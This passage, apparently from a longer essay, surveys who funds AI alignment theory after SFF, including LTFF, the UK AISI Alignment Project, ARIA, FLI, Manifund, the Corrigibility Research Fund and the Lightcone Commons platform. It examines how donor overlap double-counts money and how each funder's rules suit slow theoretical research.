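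LTFF's average grant was about $37,000, which covers a few months of a researcher's time. SFF's 2025 recommendations for Wentworth, Lorell and Payor averaged $230,000. LTFF had supported theorists before, including Wentworth in 2019 and later Tamsin Leake, who founded Orthogonal. Its total support for theory is harder to calculate, partly because 52 grantees, who together received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on them.

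The Long-Term Future Fund became an unreliable source of money in 2023. In the comments on the same report, one of its managers said that, because future funding was uncertain, the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that were good enough to fund. One person who had applied at the end of April had heard nothing. SFF's own process recommended only $73,000 for core theory groups that year, so two of the few funders open to independent theorists were short of money for them at about the same time. Lightspeed Grants, funded mainly by Tallinn, filled part of the gap that summer.

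LTFF had not stopped giving. It planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons in 2026.

### British government money

The strongest evidence that SFF was not the only source of money is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025. It offered grants of up to £1 million, and occasionally more. The project started with a little over £15 million, and partners increased the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute chose 60 projects in the first round.

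That is roughly $35 million, about as much as SFF's whole 2025 round, and all of it was for alignment. The average award was around £450,000, more than twice SFF's average core theory grant that year. If a sixth of the money went to work resembling agent foundations, it would match the total SFF recommended for core theory groups in six rounds.

It is harder to tell how much money did go to this kind of theory, because the projects cover mathematics, learning theory and economics, among other fields. Vanessa Kosoy's CORAL works in learning theory, but most learning theorists have never tried to define an agent. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called the research agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" because it includes information theory, game theory and cognitive science. The programme's definition of theory covers more than the work of SFF's core groups, so a result on the limits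 of learning algorithms could win a grant without dealing with self-trust or goals.

The selection process also differs from SFF's in ways that could help or hurt slow research. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Staff then worked with those applicants on their budgets, their plans and their explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a board judged the full proposals.

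Shortlisted theorists could count on expert readers, which SFF rarely provides. But about one in thirteen applicants succeeded, and the "feasibility" and "actionability" criteria are hard to meet for someone still looking for the right definition. Kosoy's regret bounds would meet these criteria more easily than Alex Zhu's search for a mathematical basis for ethics.

The project was also one-off funding. UK AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher with a two-year award may need a new donor in the third year, even if the award was more generous than any SFF grant.

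The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body and a partner in the Alignment Project, had begun funding research earlier. Its Safeguarded AI programme has about £59 million and aims to have AI systems produce plans together with mathematical proofs that the plans are safe according to a formal model of the world. Writing such a model requires a mathematical language for combining many smaller models, and ARIA funded teams to develop one.

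ARIA funded a team from the Topos Institute led by David Jaz Myers, working on the same theory of systems that he and Sophie Libkind published in 2025. This support weakens the case for SFF where SFF's record looks most consistent. It is much less relevant to a group like Eisenstat's, because ARIA wanted a tool for building models, which Topos already made, and no funder has a similar use for a theory of what two minds' concepts have in common.

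### Buterin, the Future of Life Institute and small donors

In 2021 Buterin also gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cryptocurrency that it sold for about $665 million, far more than he gave MIRI and enough to fund agent foundations research for decades. FLI had funded such work before, giving a MIRI researcher $250,000 in 2015 from a programme that Elon Musk financed. It has since offered fellowships in Buterin's name to doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in AI safety, which a theorist at a university could win. But FLI has focused mostly on policy and public campaigning.

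FLI has had more money than Tallinn has put through SFF in all its rounds, but it is a rather distant alternative for independent theorists like Payor or Lorell, who have little to gain from a fellowship that requires a university place.

Manifund's regrantors, individuals who each have a budget to give away, are easier to reach, but their grants are small. The larger 2025 grants that Manifund lists for various regrantors include $24,000 for research on isolating dangerous knowledge in language models, $25,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure and $20,000 for a YouTube channel. Forethought, which studies how the world should manage the transition to very powerful AI, received the most money of any project through regranting that year.

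Regrantors have influenced theory more by vouching for it, as Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd did for Timaeus. *Why I funded PIBBSS* gives one funder's reasons. Its author works at MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, and wanted more "Connectors", people who can turn exploratory theory into experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. Connectors often take years to develop, and few employers advertise for them. MATS lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, but the author thought the ideal was 12 to 24 months.

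The argument works well for mixed groups. PIBBSS can point to people who move between fields, and a donor can see that happen within a year or two. The argument gives less reason to fund someone who intends to stay in theory.

The newest small donor is the Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms started in 2026. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, a subject that MIRI researchers helped define. The fund's *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* gives a budget of $50,000 to $150,000 for the first round of grants. Harms, a longtime alignment researcher, is the only manager and had never made grants before.

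Harms also awards prizes for finished work. He gave $27,000 in July and another $48,000 in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026), to about two dozen researchers in total. The largest prize he describes, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a method of altering an AI's goals so that it accepts later updates to them. Harms deliberately passed over well-established people, including Wentworth, Yudkowsky and Soares.

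Nobody can tell in advance which theories will succeed, but with prizes a donor can wait and pay for the ones that did. However, theorists need a salary before they have produced anything to reward, and the average prize is currently about $3,000. Harms hopes the prizes will become large and predictable enough for researchers to aim for them, and planned to give more than $60,000 in December.

Some individual grantmakers share the theorists' worry about superintelligence. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* prioritizes technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems, whereas Open Philanthropy gave this category lower priority in 2025. An agent foundations researcher can therefore probably find a sympathetic grantmaker, but probably not one able to fund five years of work.

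### Counting the same money twice

Abramovitch named more than a dozen possible donors in his estimate, including SFF, LTFF, FLI, ARIA, Manifund and Longview. There are fewer independent sources of money than this list suggests, because the donors fund one another.

Tallinn helps fund several of them. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that LTFF had received $675,000 from him through SFF in 2021, equal to more than two-thirds of the $982,469 round of grants they were describing. Adding SFF's total to LTFF's for that year therefore counts the money twice. Adding Lightspeed Grants to SFF's total for late 2023 also double-counts, because SFF already includes it.

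Moskovitz also funded Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving, SFF's 2026 round, and the $10 million gift to MIRI. A theorist with 2026 grants from both SFF and Coefficient Giving might think she had two donors, though nearly all the money for both grants came from him.

| Source | Period | Amount | Theory it supported or invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF's six main rounds | Late 2022 to 2026 | $157 million | $6.1 million for core groups, $9.6 million for mixed groups |
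| Open Philanthropy to MIRI | 2016 to 2020 | $14.6 million | Agent foundations, among MIRI's other work |
| MIRI's two cryptocurrency gifts | 2021 | $20 million | The same, until 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy to Timaeus | January 2025 | $1.56 million | Singular learning theory |
| Open Philanthropy's call | 2025 | About $40 million planned | Theory of trained networks; a high bar for conceptual work |
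| LTFF | January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.2 million | Small grants, some to theorists |
| Alignment Project | First round | £27 million | Mathematics and learning theory, among other fields |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Since 2024 | About £59 million | Mathematics of world models, including work at Topos |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | July to September 2026 | $75,000 in prizes | Corrigibility |

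The amounts in the third column can't be used to compare support for theory, because most of the money from SFF, LTFF and ARIA went to other work. Still, the roughly $35 million for MIRI between 2016 and 2021 was several times larger than anything agent foundations has received from a single source since. After 2021, the clearest support for agent foundations outside any institution came from SFF, Lightspeed and LTFF, all of which had received money from Tallinn.

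### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Oliver Habryka tried to make the donors' overlap useful by putting them on one platform, *Lightcone Commons*. It keeps the core of the S-Process, which SFF runs for Tallinn and the few donors who join him, but anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can take part and bring their own evaluator.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, and aimed for another every three months. His tentative list of funders was:

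| Funder | Planned for the first round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if other funders gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| An anonymous donor | Over $3 million |
| Another anonymous donor | Over $2 million |
| LTFF | About $2 million |
| ARM Fund (AI Risk Mitigation Fund) | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

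The others' contributions add up to about $14.3 million, enough to meet Tallinn's condition. But funders could withdraw at any time before the round closed, and without the two anonymous donors the total would have been $9.3 million, too little to release Tallinn's money. Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

Funders and evaluators each submit the order in which they would spend their money. Suppose one evaluator directs $2 million and would give a theory group up to $150,000, and another directs $1 million and would give it up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the first evaluator pays the next $50,000 alone. The group receives $150,000, about $117,000 from the first evaluator and $33,000 from the second. No one can veto a grant, so a theorist still needs only one supporter with enough money.

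Several other rules should help theorists compared with SFF:

- Applicants do not need a Speculation Grant to be considered, so a mathematician whom no Speculator knows can still reach the evaluators.
- Individuals can apply directly, and the platform finds them a fiscal sponsor if their work counts as charitable.
- Matching pledges get no special boost. At SFF that boost mainly helps larger groups.
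- Evaluators may ignore applications outside their expertise and can stay on from one round to the next, keeping their earlier notes.

The last of these could matter most, because SFF's panels change every round. An evaluator who knows agent foundations could follow Eisenstat's work on the platform for years, and would need 40 to 50 hours at the start and then only 20 to 30 hours a quarter to update their recommendations. But specialists who skip what they do not know will mostly skip theory. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, plans by default to leave out anything outside his core interests.

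Habryka had confirmed seven evaluators for the first round, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who helped create agent foundations and know its mathematics. Given MIRI's change of course, they could use their budgets for theorists, a campaign to halt AI development, or both. How much either could direct depended on funders, who decide which evaluators to trust after reading their arguments.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator who directs $2 million receives $40,000 whether the money goes to one laboratory or ten theorists, but assessing ten theorists takes much longer. This gives evaluators a small reason to prefer large, easily understood organisations. A funder who cares about theory could counter this by trusting evaluators who write well about it.

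Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants by mid-November 2026 and published a report on the round. Its rules and planned budget are weaker evidence of what theorists can expect than a list of grants, but they indicate the scale. If core theory groups received the same 4.3% share as in SFF's 2026 round, they would get about $860,000 from a $20 million round. Four such rounds a year would bring them $3.4 million, more than SFF recommended for them in 2026.

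Not all of this would be new money. If LTFF gave its $2 million every quarter, that would come to $8 million a year, close to its rate of grantmaking in 2022 and early 2023. The platform imported recent applications from LTFF and Manifund, so some theorists may receive through it what they would otherwise have received directly. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the $24.3 million planned, and Tallinn could decide to give less through SFF as he gives more through the platform.

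A funder who has locked in an allocation must pay within two months, and Habryka bars anyone who doesn't from later rounds. The platform makes it easier for a theorist to find several donors at once, but none of them has to join the next round or fund a second year.

### Money from AI company shareholders

Much larger sums may be coming. lukeprog wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, partly as investments. Zvi expects many of the new donors to be people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If core theory groups got a thousandth of $10 billion, they would receive $10 million, more than SFF has recommended for them since late 2022.

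Whether they get that thousandth depends on who advises the donors. Zvi expects that new donors without advice will choose "legible, safe choices" or hand the money to cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes. They would miss small and strange opportunities, such as most agent foundations groups, and might delay giving for years. The donors will also be busy people with other expertise, and he thinks sensible ones will worry that announcing their plans would make it hard to have ordinary friendships and honest conversations.

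Some of these donors could be unusually good judges of alignment theory, since they have spent years building AI systems and have colleagues who understand the subject. The same experience may make them doubt theories that ignore how language models work. Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give, so its preference for research on existing models may also affect how money other than Moskovitz's is spent.

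Lightcone Commons is meant to offer these donors an alternative to building their own foundations. A new donor could defer to an evaluator such as Soares after a few hours of reading, or about ten if they didn't already trust anyone on the platform. Theorists might then get funding from a much larger pool of money without having to explain their technical work to the donors.

None of this had replaced SFF by December 2026. The first Lightcone Commons grants had been made only weeks earlier, the British programme was not expected to repeat its first round, and SFF was still the only one of these sources that had published core theory grants every year since 2022. Theorists still had to apply to whoever was evaluating applications that year.
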